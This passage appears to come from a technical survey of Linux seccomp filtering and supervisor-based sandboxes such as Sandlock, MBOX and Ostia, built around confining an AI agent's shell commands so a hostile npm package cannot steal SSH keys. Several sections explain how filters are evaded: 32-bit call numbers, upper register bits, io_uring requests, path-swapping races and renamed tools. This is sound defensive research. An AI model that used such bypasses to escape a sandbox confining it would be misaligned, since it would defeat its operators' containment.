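To use the network, a program first calls `socket`. The call's first argument is the address family, which is 1 for local sockets, 2 for IPv4 and 10 for IPv6. All three arguments to `socket` are plain numbers, so a filter can check them. The filter below, for 64-bit Intel and AMD machines, refuses internet sockets and allows everything else.

```
1  if architecture is not x86-64:       kill the process
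2  if call number >= 0x40000000:        kill the process
3  if call number is not 41 (socket):   allow
4  family = lower 32 bits of argument 0
5  if family is 2 or 10:                return "permission denied"
6  allow
```

This takes 11 BPF instructions. When a package script tries to open an IPv4 socket, the first two tests pass, the call number is 41 and the family is 2, so the script receives an error instead of a socket. For `read` and `write`, which are far more common, the filter stops at line 3.

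Half of the filter exists to stop programs from disguising the call. Line 1 checks the architecture because a 64-bit process can also make 32-bit system calls, which have different numbers. In the 32-bit numbering, 41 is the harmless `dup` and `socket` is 359. Without this check, a hostile script could make call 359 and line 3 would allow it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* calls omitting the check the biggest pitfall in writing filters.

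Line 2 handles x32, a variant that has the same architecture code as ordinary 64-bit calls but adds 0x40000000 to each call number. Line 4 is needed because the filter receives all 64 bits of the register that holds the address family, while the kernel uses only the lower half. If the filter compared the whole value, a program could pass 0x100000002, which does not equal 2, and the kernel would discard the upper half and create an IPv4 socket.

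This filter still lists what is forbidden, and the Linux man-pages advise listing the permitted calls instead. A list of forbidden calls needs an update whenever the kernel gains a dangerous call or option, and programs can often make the same request in another form.

Even without bugs, the filter does not fit the rules for the running example. `npm install` has to contact the package registry, which the filter prevents. The tests may start a server on the laptop and connect to it, which also requires an IPv4 or IPv6 socket. But the SSH agent listens on a local socket, which the filter allows. Blocking local sockets too would break programs that use them to communicate between their own processes. The filter also doesn't stop a process from using internet sockets that it already holds or receives from another process.

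### Why the filter cannot check connect()

A rule about the registry would naturally apply to `connect`, the call that specifies the destination. Its three arguments are a descriptor, a memory address and a length, which for a connection to the registry might be 5, 0x7ffc1a2b3c40 and 16. The IP address and port are stored at 0x7ffc1a2b3c40 in the program's memory, which a seccomp filter cannot read.

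The kernel's developers imposed this limit deliberately. The filter runs before `connect` copies the destination into the kernel, so a filter that read the destination would be open to the same check-to-use race as Systrace.

The price is that no filter can enforce a rule about a file path, an IP address or a host name. How much it can check depends on how the designers of each call arranged its arguments:

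| Call | The filter can check | The filter cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| `socket` | Address family, type, protocol | |
| `connect` | Descriptor number, length of the address | IP address and port, or the path of a local socket |
| `openat` | Whether the program asks to read or write | Path |
| `openat2` | Almost nothing | Path, and whether the program asks to read or write |
| `execve` | Nothing useful | Program, its arguments and its environment |
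| `clone` | Options for the new process | |
| `clone3` | Almost nothing | Options for the new process |

Newer calls such as `openat2` and `clone3` are harder to filter because they put their options in memory, which lets developers add more later. Filters commonly handle `clone3` by returning the error that means "this call does not exist". The C library then falls back to the older `clone`, whose options the filter can check.

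Numbers in registers can be ambiguous too. A filter can check whether a program is calling connect on descriptor 5, but it has no access to the descriptor table, so it cannot distinguish a local socket from an internet socket. It also cannot keep its own record of sockets the way Janus did.

Sandbox builders therefore combine seccomp with other mechanisms. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox for agents' commands that uses a seccomp filter mainly to block calls that are never allowed. Landlock, which checks access deeper in the kernel, enforces fixed rules about file paths. When the policy names particular hosts, a supervisor handles `connect`. It copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, much as Ostia's supervisor did.

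### What filtering costs

Unlike Janus, which left `read` and `write` alone, a seccomp filter applies to every system call, so even a small delay adds up.

YiFei Zhu's patch series *eBPF seccomp filters* (2021) reports a test of one million trivial system calls, half of which the filter denied. The calls took 0.08 seconds with a filter in the kernel and 3.4 seconds when seccomp passed them to a supervisor, about 42 times as long. In a virtual machine the ratio was about 85. The test used an experimental kind of filter. It also had no run without a filter, so it doesn't show how much time the filter itself adds.

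How much seccomp slows a program depends on the filter. A list of permitted calls is usually a long series of comparisons, and the kernel reaches a call near the end only after making all the earlier ones. Jia and colleagues note that a policy too long for one filter needs several, and that processor-level protections against Spectre attacks make moving between filters slow. When they stored the results of earlier checks, some applications ran up to 10 percent faster, which suggests that long filters had been slowing them noticeably.

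For a sandbox around an agent's commands, the delay is probably too small to notice. Wang and Zheng, who developed Sandlock, measured no loss of throughput when they ran the database server Redis in it, and starting a sandbox took about 5 milliseconds. These results are preliminary, come from one workstation, and apply to a design that sends only selected calls to the supervisor.

Since version 5.11, released in early 2021, Linux has avoided much of the work of running filters by examining each one when a process installs it. For every system call number, the kernel follows the filter's instructions with only the number and the architecture filled in. If the filter reaches "allow" without needing anything else, the kernel marks that call as always allowed. When the process later makes that call, the kernel checks the mark and skips the filter. With several filters, a call keeps its mark only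 if all of them always allow it.

With the filter above, the kernel would mark every ordinary 64-bit call except `socket`, the only one for which the filter reads an argument. For a process that reads thousands of small files, as `npm install` does, the only filtering overhead would be checking the mark. Marking does not speed up calls that a filter denies or passes to a supervisor.

### io_uring and other gaps

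A seccomp filter can check only operations that arrive as system calls. In 2019, Linux gained io_uring, an interface that lets a program request operations through a queue in memory shared with the kernel. The program writes requests such as "open this file" or "send this data" into the queue, then makes a single system call, `io_uring_enter`, to have the kernel process them all. In one mode, a kernel thread checks the queue for requests, so the program does not have to make even that call. Making fewer system calls saves time for servers that perform many small operations.

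Seccomp filters apply to the calls that set up and run the queue, but not to the requests inside it. Since Linux 5.19, one of those requests creates a socket. A package script could therefore set up a queue and request an IPv4 socket through it, bypassing the example filter without making call 41.

The usual remedy is to block io_uring with a filter that returns an error for `io_uring_setup`, which creates the queue, and for the two calls that operate on an existing queue, in case a process has inherited one. Docker's default filter does this. Most programs lose only some speed, because software that uses io_uring generally has to run on older kernels too and can work without it. Node.js's input and output library, for example, uses ordinary system calls if it cannot create a queue. Checks deeper in the kernel, such as Landlock's, still apply to io_uring requests, because opening a file through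 the queue runs the same kernel code as an ordinary call.

Another way around a filter was to use `ptrace`, the debugging interface, to change a system call after the filter had approved it. According to the Linux man-pages, this works only on kernels before version 4.8, which do not run the filter again after the change. The Linux kernel documentation still includes the warning without a version number, so developers who rely on it may forbid more than they need to. Denying `ptrace` is still sensible, since tests rarely use it.

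A few operations never reach the filter because they don't enter the kernel. On many machines, for example, programs read the clock through code that the kernel places in their own memory, so a filter that denies `clock_gettime` has no effect. On a different machine, the same function may make a real system call, which the filter blocks, and a program that passed its tests under the filter then fails.

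Seccomp's most important limit is that the system calls a filter allows still run the same kernel code, and a bug in that code is as dangerous as it would be without seccomp. According to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), Linux has roughly 340 system calls and Docker's default filter blocks 40 to 50 of them. This removes some rarely used and risky parts of the kernel from the attack surface, but the file system and network code remain. The number of blocked calls is a crude measure of the reduction in attack surface, because some calls lead to far more code than others.

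The Linux kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". It describes seccomp as a tool for building sandboxes, and leaves rules about what a program may do with particular data to other mechanisms. A seccomp filter alone can't protect the SSH keys in the running example. `npm install` has to open thousands of files, so any usable filter must allow `openat`, which also lets a script open the keys.

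### Proposals for more capable filters

Seccomp filters use classic BPF, the older of two versions of the BPF language. Other parts of the kernel use the newer version, extended BPF (eBPF), whose programs can store data between runs and call selected kernel functions. The kernel translates each classic filter into eBPF internally, which makes the filter run faster, but the filter's author cannot use eBPF's additional features.

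Jia and colleagues give an example of why a filter might need to keep track of earlier calls. The tool runc, which starts containers for Docker, sometimes has to install the filter while it still has administrator rights. It then drops those rights and calls `execve` to start the container's program. The filter must allow this call, but it cannot record that the call has happened, so it keeps allowing `execve` for as long as the container runs. An eBPF filter could allow the first call and refuse any later ones.

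Servers have a similar problem because they need different system calls during startup than when answering requests. A process can add a stricter filter after startup, but it can never regain a call that an earlier filter denied, so the startup filter must allow everything the later phase needs. Jia and colleagues built eBPF filters that switch rules between the phases, which reduced the set of calls available during startup by up to 55.4 percent compared with classic filters. The security benefit is limited, because attackers usually reach a server through its requests, after startup.

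Their design also lets a filter limit how often a program makes a system call or prevent two calls from running at the same time. Preventing simultaneous calls could protect a machine against a known kernel race condition until its owner installs a fix.

An agent harness has less need for filters that keep state between system calls, because it starts each command as a new process and can give `npm install` one filter and the tests another. It can't do this when the model puts both into a single shell command, because the shell and everything it starts share the filter the harness chose at the beginning.

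Developers have proposed eBPF filters several times. Zhu's 2021 patch series, which extended Sargun Dhillon's 2018 patches, let filters store data and read the program's memory. Zhu warned that the argument race remained and that nobody should base a policy on what a filter read from that memory, so the patches would not have made rules about paths or internet addresses safe.

Cook (2021), who maintains seccomp, replied that the work was very interesting but that he could not accept it. Ordinary users can use seccomp, and there was no convincing plan for letting them load eBPF programs safely. He also considered eBPF too unreliable for a sandbox to depend on. He had searched its code history for fixes that mentioned problems such as overflows, leaks or the use of freed memory, and found 12 to 18 each year from 2017 to 2020.

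Such a search is rough, since a "leak" may only waste memory, but the objection does not depend on the exact number. People install a sandbox because they expect hostile code, and this change would have let ordinary processes use a complicated part of the kernel in which developers were still finding about a dozen such faults a year. Cook considered whether a filter could reduce the risk by denying `bpf`, the call that loads eBPF programs. That would make the new filters nearly useless in a container launcher, which has to load them itself.

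Lutomirski (2021), another kernel developer, distinguished between the proposal's two changes, using the eBPF language and using features that keep state. Adopting the language alone would be a small step because the kernel already translates filters into it, but most of the benefits come from keeping state. In a later talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, supporters suggested limiting eBPF filters to the administrator. This would suit container tools that already run with administrator rights, but it would not help an agent harness that runs under the developer's own account.

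None of these proposals has entered the kernel. The gVisor project, which runs programs on its own kernel, reported in 2024 that seccomp filters could still use only classic BPF. In August 2026, Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues wrote in *SysComb* that the version by Jia and colleagues had not gained enough support among kernel developers.

SysComb avoids the need for their approval by leaving seccomp as it is and attaching eBPF programs to the points in the kernel where system calls begin, through an interface that Linux already provides for tracing. Other eBPF programs detect when the application reaches a point the developer has marked in its code, such as the end of startup, and switch to a different list of permitted calls. SysComb also records which switches are normal, so that an attacker who has taken over the program cannot switch to a more permissive list. Rossi and colleagues report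 that it slows programs about as much as seccomp does, and it runs on unmodified kernels from version 6.6. However, loading the eBPF programs requires administrator rights, so a harness could use SysComb only if the laptop's owner had set it up beforehand.

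## Working out which system calls a program needs

If a filter's list of permitted calls omits one that the program needs, the program fails when it makes that call, perhaps months later. If the list includes calls that the program never makes, an attacker who takes over the program can use them to reach more of the kernel's code. Few programmers know which system calls their software makes, because libraries make most of them. To build these lists, developers have written one for all programs, written one for each kind of program, recorded the calls a program makes while it runs, and analysed its machine code.

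### One list for all containers

A Docker container is a group of processes with a private view of the system, and it shares the host's kernel. Docker applies the same seccomp profile to every container unless the user supplies another. Docker says this profile blocks around 44 system calls, while *Confine*, by Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, reports 49, plus four that it blocks only partly.

Docker gives a reason for each blocked call. Some calls affect things that all containers share, such as the system clock and the kernel's key store. Others, such as mounting a file system, already require administrator powers, so the filter is a second barrier. `open_by_handle_at` once let programs escape from containers. Docker also updates the list as new flaws appear. After CVE-2026-31431, a flaw that let a program gain privileges through the kernel's encryption interface, Docker blocked the socket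 address family for that interface. On some processor types, programs can also create sockets through an older combined call, `socketcall`, so the profile denies that call entirely.

Docker describes its default seccomp profile as "moderately protective". The profile has to work for databases, compilers and web servers, so it permits nearly everything ordinary software does. `npm install`, for example, should work under it.

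### A list for each kind of program

*MAPbox* (Acharya and Raje, 2000) proposed that the provider of a program label it with a class, such as "compiler" or "browser", and that the user decide what each class may do. They modelled this on MIME types, the labels that identify a downloaded file's format. MAPbox intercepted calls on Solaris much as Janus did, so its rules could cover file paths and network addresses as well as call numbers.

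Acharya and Raje recorded the system calls of 50 programs and defined 14 classes of program. A compiler may read and write files in its home directory, read libraries and start other programs of its class, but it may not use the network. A shell may start programs from listed directories, but it may not use the network either. The rules describe what each kind of program should need, and some programs use more. The Solaris C compiler, for example, failed because it tried to contact a licence server.

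Nine programs failed in a test of 100 that included the original 50. Five of the nine made requests that Acharya and Raje considered unsafe. The compiler gcc and the editor Emacs failed because they found their current directory by walking up through the parent directories, and MAPbox refused all relative paths. A mailing script failed because it started the `date` program.

Acharya and Raje then ran every program under a wrong label, and none completed its work. They took this as evidence that the classes were not too permissive, but they had chosen labels that denied each program something it needed, so failures were likely. The test also didn't cover a hostile program with an accurate label, which can do any damage that its class permits.

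`npm install` doesn't fit any of the 14 classes. A "netclient" may contact a server but not start other programs, while shells and compilers may start programs but not use the network. A new class for package managers would have to permit both, which would also let a hostile script use the network.

### Recording what a program does

Systrace could generate its rules from a training run, and the same method works for seccomp. A developer runs the program, logs its system calls with `strace`, and permits those calls. The resulting list is short but omits any call the program makes only in situations that did not arise during the run.

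Ghavamnia and colleagues found three such cases in the web server Nginx. With caching on, Nginx calls `unlink` to delete old files, but only once the cache is full. A longer recording captures this call only if the traffic includes requests for enough different files to fill the cache. Nginx uses `lstat` only to display a directory listing, which visitors rarely request. It uses `getsockopt` and `getsockname` only when an administrator replaces the running program with a new version without dropping connections. A filter made from ordinary traffic would block all four calls, and the first failure might come when heavy traffic fills the cache.

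More varied tests reduce this problem, and language models can write them. In *AI-assisted sandboxing container policy generation*, Vo and Liljestrand (2026) have a model read a program's documentation, list its features and write test scripts for normal use, errors and simultaneous requests. Their system runs each script and lets the model repair a faulty one up to three times. It then runs the working scripts under `strace` and builds a seccomp profile from the observed calls and a risk score for each.

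| Container image | Tests generated | Calls permitted | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 439 | 155 | 24 of 25 |
| Elasticsearch | 351 | 138 | 24 of 25 |
| Memcached | 489 | 63 | 20 of 20 |

These early results come from a poster and do not show whether the profiles break anything. Vo and Liljestrand plan to check this by running 20 percent of the tests inside the protected container. That check may be too easy, because the tests come from the same model, and a feature its tests left out would be missing from both the profile and the check.

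Their design also uses a model while the container runs. Seccomp still blocks every call outside the profile. For risky calls or unusual sequences that the profile permits, the system looks for a match in the recordings and queries the model if it finds none.

### Analysing the machine code

Static analysis examines a program without running it, so it can find code that never runs, such as code that deletes cached files when the cache fills up. A tool can find each instruction that makes a system call and work backward to the call's number, which the program usually puts in a register just before the call.

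A filter that allowed all these numbers would permit almost every system call, because nearly every program loads the C library, which contains code for most of them. The tool therefore has to work out which functions the program can reach. It starts where execution begins and follows each function call, including calls into libraries. Function pointers make this difficult, since a program may store a function's address in memory and call the function later. The tool often cannot determine which function will be called, so it has to include every plausible candidate.

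*sysfilter*, by DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues, describes a tool of the same name that analyses compiled programs, without their source code, to find the system calls they may make. If reachable code stores or passes on a function's address, the tool counts that function as one that could be called through a pointer. It then attaches a seccomp filter that ends the process if it makes a system call the analysis did not find. Plugins that a program loads while running are harder to cover, and the user may have to list them.

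Confine, by Ghavamnia and colleagues, does the same for whole containers. It starts the container and records which programs run in the first 30 seconds, then analyses those programs statically. The recording only has to identify the programs, so the container doesn't need a realistic workload. If a program starts later, the user has to add it by hand.

*Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (Canella, Werner and colleagues, 2020) presents Chestnut, a tool with versions for source code and compiled programs. When a program calls a function through a pointer, the source-code version considers only functions whose type matches the pointer, which is much faster than tracing where each pointer might lead. An optional recording step adds system calls that the analysis missed.

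| Tool | Tested on | System calls | Known kernel flaws | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sysfilter | 411 programs, about 38,500 tests | Median of 90 out of 347 permitted, across some 30,000 Debian programs | For each of 23 flaws, between 0.09 and 64 percent of programs could still reach it | None |
| Confine | 150 Docker images | At least 145 of 326 blocked for more than half of the images | 51 out of reach, besides the 25 that Docker's default profile covers | None, according to its developers |
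| Chestnut | 18 programs | On average 302 of 349 blocked from source code, 288 from compiled programs | More than 62 percent of 175 out of reach on average | `git diff` and `git log`, until the recording step added calls |

Chestnut's averages would be lower for most large programs, because ten of the 18 programs tested are small utilities such as `pwd` and `true`. For the eight larger ones, which include Git, Redis and Nginx, the published figures show that Chestnut mitigates an average of only 36 to 38 percent of the kernel flaws, depending on the version of the tool.

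The range for sysfilter is wide because some calls are far more common than others. With filtering, only 0.4 percent of the Debian programs could still reach a flaw in `ptrace`, but 64 percent could reach one that involves `clone`, the call that creates processes and threads. Filtering therefore does little about flaws in calls that most programs need.

### Two kinds of error

Static tools are designed to permit too many calls rather than too few. *B-Side* (2024), which presents another such tool, describes missing a system call as "unacceptable in production", because the filter would then stop a program behaving correctly. Static tools still miss some calls. Chestnut's recording step had to add 13 for the database sqlite3, and Canella and colleagues attribute the omissions to unfinished parts of their prototype.

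Permitting too many calls is more common. When Canella and colleagues tested mutool, a program for PDF files, they saw it make only about a quarter of the calls that Chestnut permitted. This probably overstates the excess, since their tests did not run all the code. For three programs where they measured coverage, the tests executed between 59 and 77 percent of the lines.

The two methods gave quite different results for Memcached. Vo and Liljestrand's recordings led to 63 permitted calls for the whole container, while Chestnut permitted 88 or 102 for the program alone, depending on the version. The comparison is rough because the setups differ. Chestnut's extra calls could include some that Memcached never needs and others that it needs in situations no test produced, and the two lists aren't enough to tell them apart.

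The excess can include dangerous calls. Chestnut had to allow `execve` for Redis, sqlite3 and the Apache web server. An attacker who has taken over one of these programs can use `execve` to start a shell.

### A shorter list after startup

Servers often need `execve` only while they start. Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, in *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction*, therefore make a separate list of allowed system calls for the period when a server answers requests. A person identifies the function where this period begins, such as `child_main` in Apache. Their tool then works out which calls the server can still reach from that function and installs a filter there that blocks the rest.

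The analysis has to be more precise than for a single list, because one wrong guess about a pointer can keep `execve` available. A standard method listed 136 functions that one pointer in Apache might call. Ghavamnia and colleagues checked them by hand and found that only seven were possible. They removed many such errors by comparing argument types and checking where the program obtains each function's address.

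On six servers, their method blocked 51 percent more security-critical calls than tools that make a single list for a program's entire run. It prevented attackers from reaching 53 known kernel flaws, including 13 that those tools left reachable. *SysPart* extends the idea to servers whose source code is unavailable and automatically finds where the request-handling phase starts.

Containers also have a startup phase when small helper programs prepare the system for the main one. A later version of *Confine* adds a second filter when the main program starts, which increased the number of blocked calls by 25 percent on average across 27 images.

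### When a library update breaks a correct list

A program's list of system calls can become wrong even when the program has not changed, because most programs load the C library from a separate file that the operating system updates independently. For example, the GNU C library created threads with `clone` until version 2.34, which began trying the newer `clone3` first.

Suppose a developer made a correct list with the older library, so it contains `clone` but not `clone3`. After the update, the program tries to create a thread with `clone3`, and the filter blocks the call. If the filter kills the process, as sysfilter's does, the program crashes. If it returns "permission denied", as Docker's profile does for calls it doesn't list, the library doesn't fall back to `clone` and can't create the thread.

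An updated library has to be analyzed again, or the program's system calls recorded again if the list came from a recording. Confine, for example, maps the C library's functions to the system calls they make, and it has to build a new map for each version of the library.

Developers can avoid the problem by compiling a program and its libraries into a single file, which changes only when they rebuild it. Canella and colleagues did this for a six-month trial in which a filtered Nginx server handled about 100,000 requests without making a blocked call. The trial is good evidence that Chestnut found the calls Nginx needed, but it could not have revealed a failure caused by a library update.

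### Lists for an agent's commands

Static analysis and recording both require the program to exist before anyone makes the list. But an agent may write a script halfway through its task, install a compiler to build a package and then run the result. Confine's 30-second recording would probably capture the shell in the agent's container but not a compiler that the agent starts an hour later.

Chestnut and sysfilter also assume that the program is benign and that an attacker can only exploit a bug in it. That assumption fails for a hostile package in the running example. Recording `npm install` would add the hostile script's calls to the list of allowed calls, as with Systrace's training mode, and static analysis would add any calls it finds in the package's compiled code.

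An analysis of Node.js finds the system calls it can make for any script, so a JavaScript package's harmless test and a script that steals keys get the same list. PHP websites have a related problem. In *Making (Only) the Right Calls*, Lei and Shue criticise earlier filters for permitting every call that could occur anywhere in an application.

DeMarinis and colleagues state that sysfilter isn't suited to command interpreters or other programs that run arbitrary scripts. They also left out tests that started arbitrary external programs, so their finding that nothing broke does not apply to an agent's shell.

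Because child processes inherit filters, a shell's list must include every call needed by any program it may start. In an example by DeMarinis and colleagues, a program that needs four calls starts another that needs 16, and both must run with the combined list of 18. When the second program starts, their tool can remove the calls that only the first one needs, but this requires knowing in advance which programs will start which others. The tool could determine this from the code for about 30 percent of the places where programs call `execve`. A shell takes the program's name from the command it receives, and in an LLM agent the model writes that command during the task.

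The combined set of required calls grows quickly, even for simple tools. In sysfilter's analysis, the 100 programs in GNU Coreutils, such as `ls` and `cp`, together need 148 of the 347 calls, while the simplest programs need about 40 each. An agent's shell also has to run Node.js, Git, compilers and package managers.

Wang and Zheng argue that a fixed policy does not suit agents because someone has to write it before the agent decides what to run. I found no measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how many system calls an agent's commands need, or how often a generated list would break them. Vo and Liljestrand used a model to help write policies, but only for servers whose software was known beforehand. The claim that these methods transfer poorly to agents therefore rests on argument rather than measurement, but the argument is strong because child processes inherit their parent's filters.

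A harness can still use a broad list like Docker's, which works without tailoring to a particular program and blocks access to rarely used kernel code. For commands known in advance, such as a project's usual tests, it could add a narrower list built from recordings. Neither list would protect the SSH keys, since a seccomp filter cannot check which file a script opens or which server it contacts. Wang and Zheng point out that the harness often has information that a fixed policy cannot include, such as which tool is running and whether it should start other programs at all. They conclude that the harness should be able to observe a command's system calls and tighten the rules while the command runs.

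## Passing decisions to a supervising process

A seccomp filter can't check a file path or an internet address, but it can return `USER_NOTIF` to pass the call to a process that can. This mechanism, called seccomp user notification, arrived with Linux 5.0 in 2019, and one of its main early uses was in containers. A program in a container may need to create a device file or mount a disk, which requires administrator powers that operators don't want to give it. Brauner's *Supervising and emulating syscalls* describes a privileged supervisor outside the container that creates the device file if the device is on a list of allowed devices and otherwise returns an error.

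An agent's sandbox can use the same mechanism to restrict a program instead of helping it past a restriction, but restricting a program safely is harder.

### From suspension to reply

Suppose a test program calls `openat` to read `/home/ana/project/data.json`, and the filter passes `openat` to a supervisor. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* sets out the sequence:

1. Before the test program starts, its process installs the filter with an extra flag. The kernel returns a file descriptor for receiving notifications, and the supervisor obtains a copy of it.
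2. The program calls `openat`. The filter returns `USER_NOTIF`, and the kernel puts the calling thread to sleep without executing the call.
3. The supervisor reads a message from its descriptor. The message contains the 64-byte record that the filter received, the thread's ID and a number that identifies the request.
4. The record holds only the memory address of the path. The supervisor opens a special file through which Linux exposes the program's memory, and reads the path from there.
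5. The supervisor asks the kernel whether the request is still pending. If the thread has died, its ID may already belong to another process, and the supervisor may have opened the wrong memory.
6. The supervisor replies, and the kernel wakes the thread.

The supervisor can reply by denying the call, and the program then receives an error code. It can also perform the operation itself and give the kernel a result, which the kernel returns to the program as if the original call had run. Since Linux 5.5, it can also tell the kernel to continue with the original call.

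### Why "continue" brings back the race

Letting the call continue is the easiest choice, because the supervisor doesn't have to reproduce the operation. But the kernel then reads the path from the program's memory again, which brings back the race that Watson exploited in Systrace. While the calling thread sleeps, another thread can replace the path the supervisor checked, `/home/ana/project/data.json`, with `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, so the kernel opens the SSH key instead of the project file.

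The Linux man-pages therefore state that nobody should use notifications to implement a security policy. Kinvolk's *Bringing Seccomp Notify to Runc and Kubernetes* (2022) repeats the warning for container tools. The warning covers more cases than the reason for it does, since the race over arguments arises only when the kernel rereads the program's memory. Letting the call continue is also safe if another mechanism would block a harmful version of it. For example, if a kernel rule already denies access to the SSH keys, the program can't reach them by changing the path.

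To avoid the race, the supervisor copies the path once, checks the copy and uses it to open the file. It then installs the resulting descriptor in the program's descriptor table, which Linux has allowed since version 5.9. The program continues as if it had opened the file itself. Ostia did much the same in 2004, but needed its own kernel module.

Like Ostia's supervisor, this one has to interpret each request as the kernel would have for the program. This is easy to get wrong, even in the manual's sample code, which passes the program's directory descriptor number straight to the supervisor's own `openat` call. There, the number refers to an entry in the supervisor's descriptor table. This doesn't affect absolute paths, but a relative path could lead to a different file.

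A signal can also interrupt the suspended call, and the program can then continue and reuse the memory that held the path. A supervisor that reads that memory afterward gets arbitrary bytes, so after each read it must check that the request is still pending before using the data.

If the supervisor crashes, later calls that need it fail with "function not implemented". This protects the keys but stops the program from working. In a talk at All Systems Go! (2025), developers who used notifications in KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines under the container manager Kubernetes, said their main constraint was the supervisor's resilience. Linux also allows only one filter with a notification descriptor per thread, so a sandbox can't add its own supervisor inside a container that already has one.

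### MBOX: keeping file changes apart

*Practical and Effective Sandboxing for Non-root Users* (Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes MBOX, a sandbox built before user notification existed. MBOX let a program run normally but kept its changes away from the owner's files. A seccomp filter selected the relevant calls and passed them to a tracing process through `ptrace`.

When the program opened an existing file for writing, MBOX copied the file to a separate directory and changed the call's path to point to the copy. Later reads of that file also went to the copy. If the program deleted a file, MBOX made it appear gone but kept the original. When the program ended, MBOX listed the changes, and the user could inspect them and choose which to commit. MBOX also kept a hash, a short fingerprint, of each original file it copied. If the original had since changed, MBOX reported a conflict and left the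 merging to the user.

MBOX let the kernel carry out the calls, so it had to protect the paths from other threads. It reserved a page of the program's memory that the program could read but not write, placed the new path there and pointed the call at it. If the program tried to change the page's protection, MBOX killed the program. Because MBOX used a page of its own, it avoided the compatibility problem that Watson noted with read-only pages. But it did not prevent races over symbolic links.

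Kim and Zeldovich anticipated part of the running example with a profile that stops a build script from reading the keys in `~/.ssh`. The profile hides the home directory but leaves the current directory accessible.

MBOX's measured slowdown depended on the program. A numerical benchmark took 0.1 percent longer. Unpacking the Linux source code took 20.9 percent longer, although MBOX intercepted only 90,000 of the 543,000 system calls involved. Compiling Linux with four parallel jobs took 45.2 percent longer, or 110.1 percent longer when `ptrace` stopped the program at every system call.

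### Sandlock's division of work

Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's sandbox for agents' commands, sends as few calls as possible to its supervisor. It gives the kernel any rule it can decide before the command starts. The supervisor handles only decisions that depend on what the program requests while running. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide without a race, Sandlock denies the operation.

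| Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Which directories the command may read or write | Landlock, which checks files after the kernel has found them |
| Which TCP ports it may connect to, on any host | Landlock |
| System calls that it may never make | Seccomp filter |
| Which hosts it may contact | Supervisor |
| Which HTTP requests it may send | Local proxy, to which the supervisor redirects the connection |
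| Whether its file changes take effect | Supervisor, or a special file system |
| How many processes and how much memory it may use | Supervisor |

In the running example, Landlock alone would keep `npm install` from opening the key files. A Landlock rule doesn't depend on the supervisor reading a path correctly, and it adds no switching between processes when npm opens thousands of files.

To start a command, the harness creates a child process, which applies the restrictions to itself. The child then waits until the supervisor is ready before executing the command, so no package script can run unsupervised. None of this requires administrator rights. By default, Sandlock starts only on Linux 6.12 or later. According to Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026), the documentation for one of Sandlock's programming interfaces, a developer can now skip individual protections that an older kernel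 lacks.

Other sandboxes use similar designs. Landstrip, by Jarkko Sakkinen, combines Landlock with a small supervisor for `bind` and `connect`, though it can't yet allow or deny hosts by domain name. Syd performs system calls on the program's behalf to avoid the races that affected Systrace.

### Contacting only the registry

If the policy allows `npm install` to contact `registry.npmjs.org` on port 443, Sandlock looks up the name once, before the command starts, and permits only the addresses it finds. This "pinning" prevents DNS rebinding, in which an attacker later makes a permitted name point to a different address. It also rules out wildcards such as `*.npmjs.org`, because Sandlock must resolve every permitted name in advance.

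When npm calls `connect`, the supervisor compares its own copy of the destination with the pinned addresses. It then duplicates npm's socket descriptor and connects the duplicate. Both descriptors refer to the same socket, so npm can use the connection.

Checking addresses is still too imprecise because many websites can share one address. Wang and Zheng point out that a program allowed to contact OpenAI's servers might reach an attacker's service at the same address. Sandlock can therefore also restrict the method, host and path of HTTP requests. The supervisor redirects the connection to a local proxy, which reads each request and forwards only those the rules permit.

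A rule that allowed only `GET` requests to the registry would stop a script from publishing a package that contains the SSH key, because npm uploads packages with `PUT`. But the registry uses HTTPS, so the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and npm must trust a certificate authority set up for the sandbox. Without that authority, Sandlock can check only the address and port.

### Tightening the rules when the tests start

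An agent may run `npm install && npm test` as a single command, but the tests should not have the network access that the installation needs. Sandlock lets the harness's developer supply a function that the supervisor calls when the program makes certain system calls. For `execve`, the function receives the new program's arguments, so it can detect the test runner and withdraw network access for the rest of the command. According to Multikernel's documentation, the function can also permit more addresses, but only within a limit fixed at the start.

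As in Ostia, the supervisor can't perform `execve` on the program's behalf, so Sandlock has to let the original call continue. This would normally reopen the argument race. Before reading the arguments, Sandlock therefore uses `ptrace` to freeze every other thread and process that could share the caller's memory. It also tracks newly created processes so that the freeze covers them too. If the system doesn't permit this, Sandlock denies the `execve`.

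Even arguments that nobody can change are poor evidence of what a program will do. An example in Multikernel's documentation denies any command whose arguments contain "curl", the name of a common download tool. A hostile script can evade this rule by renaming the tool or writing its own. Wang and Zheng acknowledge this and describe the arguments as a signal for tightening the rules, while Landlock, seccomp and the network rules contain the program. If the function only removes permissions, a mistaken match may break the tests but can't expose anything.

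Tightening may also come too late for some connections, because an installation script could leave a background process running with a connection already open. Sandlock intercepts `connect` and the various `send` calls, but Wang and Zheng don't list `write` among the intercepted calls, and it can also send data over an open connection. If the harness can separate installation from testing, it is safer to run each in its own sandbox and end every process from the installation before the tests begin.

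### Committing or discarding file changes

Sandlock can capture file changes as MBOX did. Its supervisor redirects writes to a separate directory and merges that directory with the original files when the program reads a file or lists a directory. Alternatively, a file system called BranchFS can capture the changes without consulting the supervisor for each operation.

When the command ends, the harness can commit the changes, discard them or set them aside for inspection. It can also request a dry run, which reports the files that the command would have added, changed or deleted and then discards the changes.

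According to Multikernel's documentation, Sandlock by default commits a command's changes if the command succeeds and discards them if it fails. This is useful when an installation breaks halfway, but it offers little protection against a hostile package. A script can plant a Git hook and exit normally, and Sandlock would then commit the hook with the other changes.

A more careful harness would set the changes aside, check them for modified Git hooks and agent configuration, and only then commit them. It would have to automate this check, since no owner will read thousands of new files in `node_modules`. A dry run followed by a real one is less reliable, because the package may behave differently the second time.

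Discarding files also can't recall data that has left the machine. Wang and Zheng suggest that the proxy could hold outgoing HTTP requests until the harness approves the command's results. This might work for a command that only sends a report when it finishes, but `npm install` needs the registry's answer to one request before it can make the next, so holding its requests would stop it.

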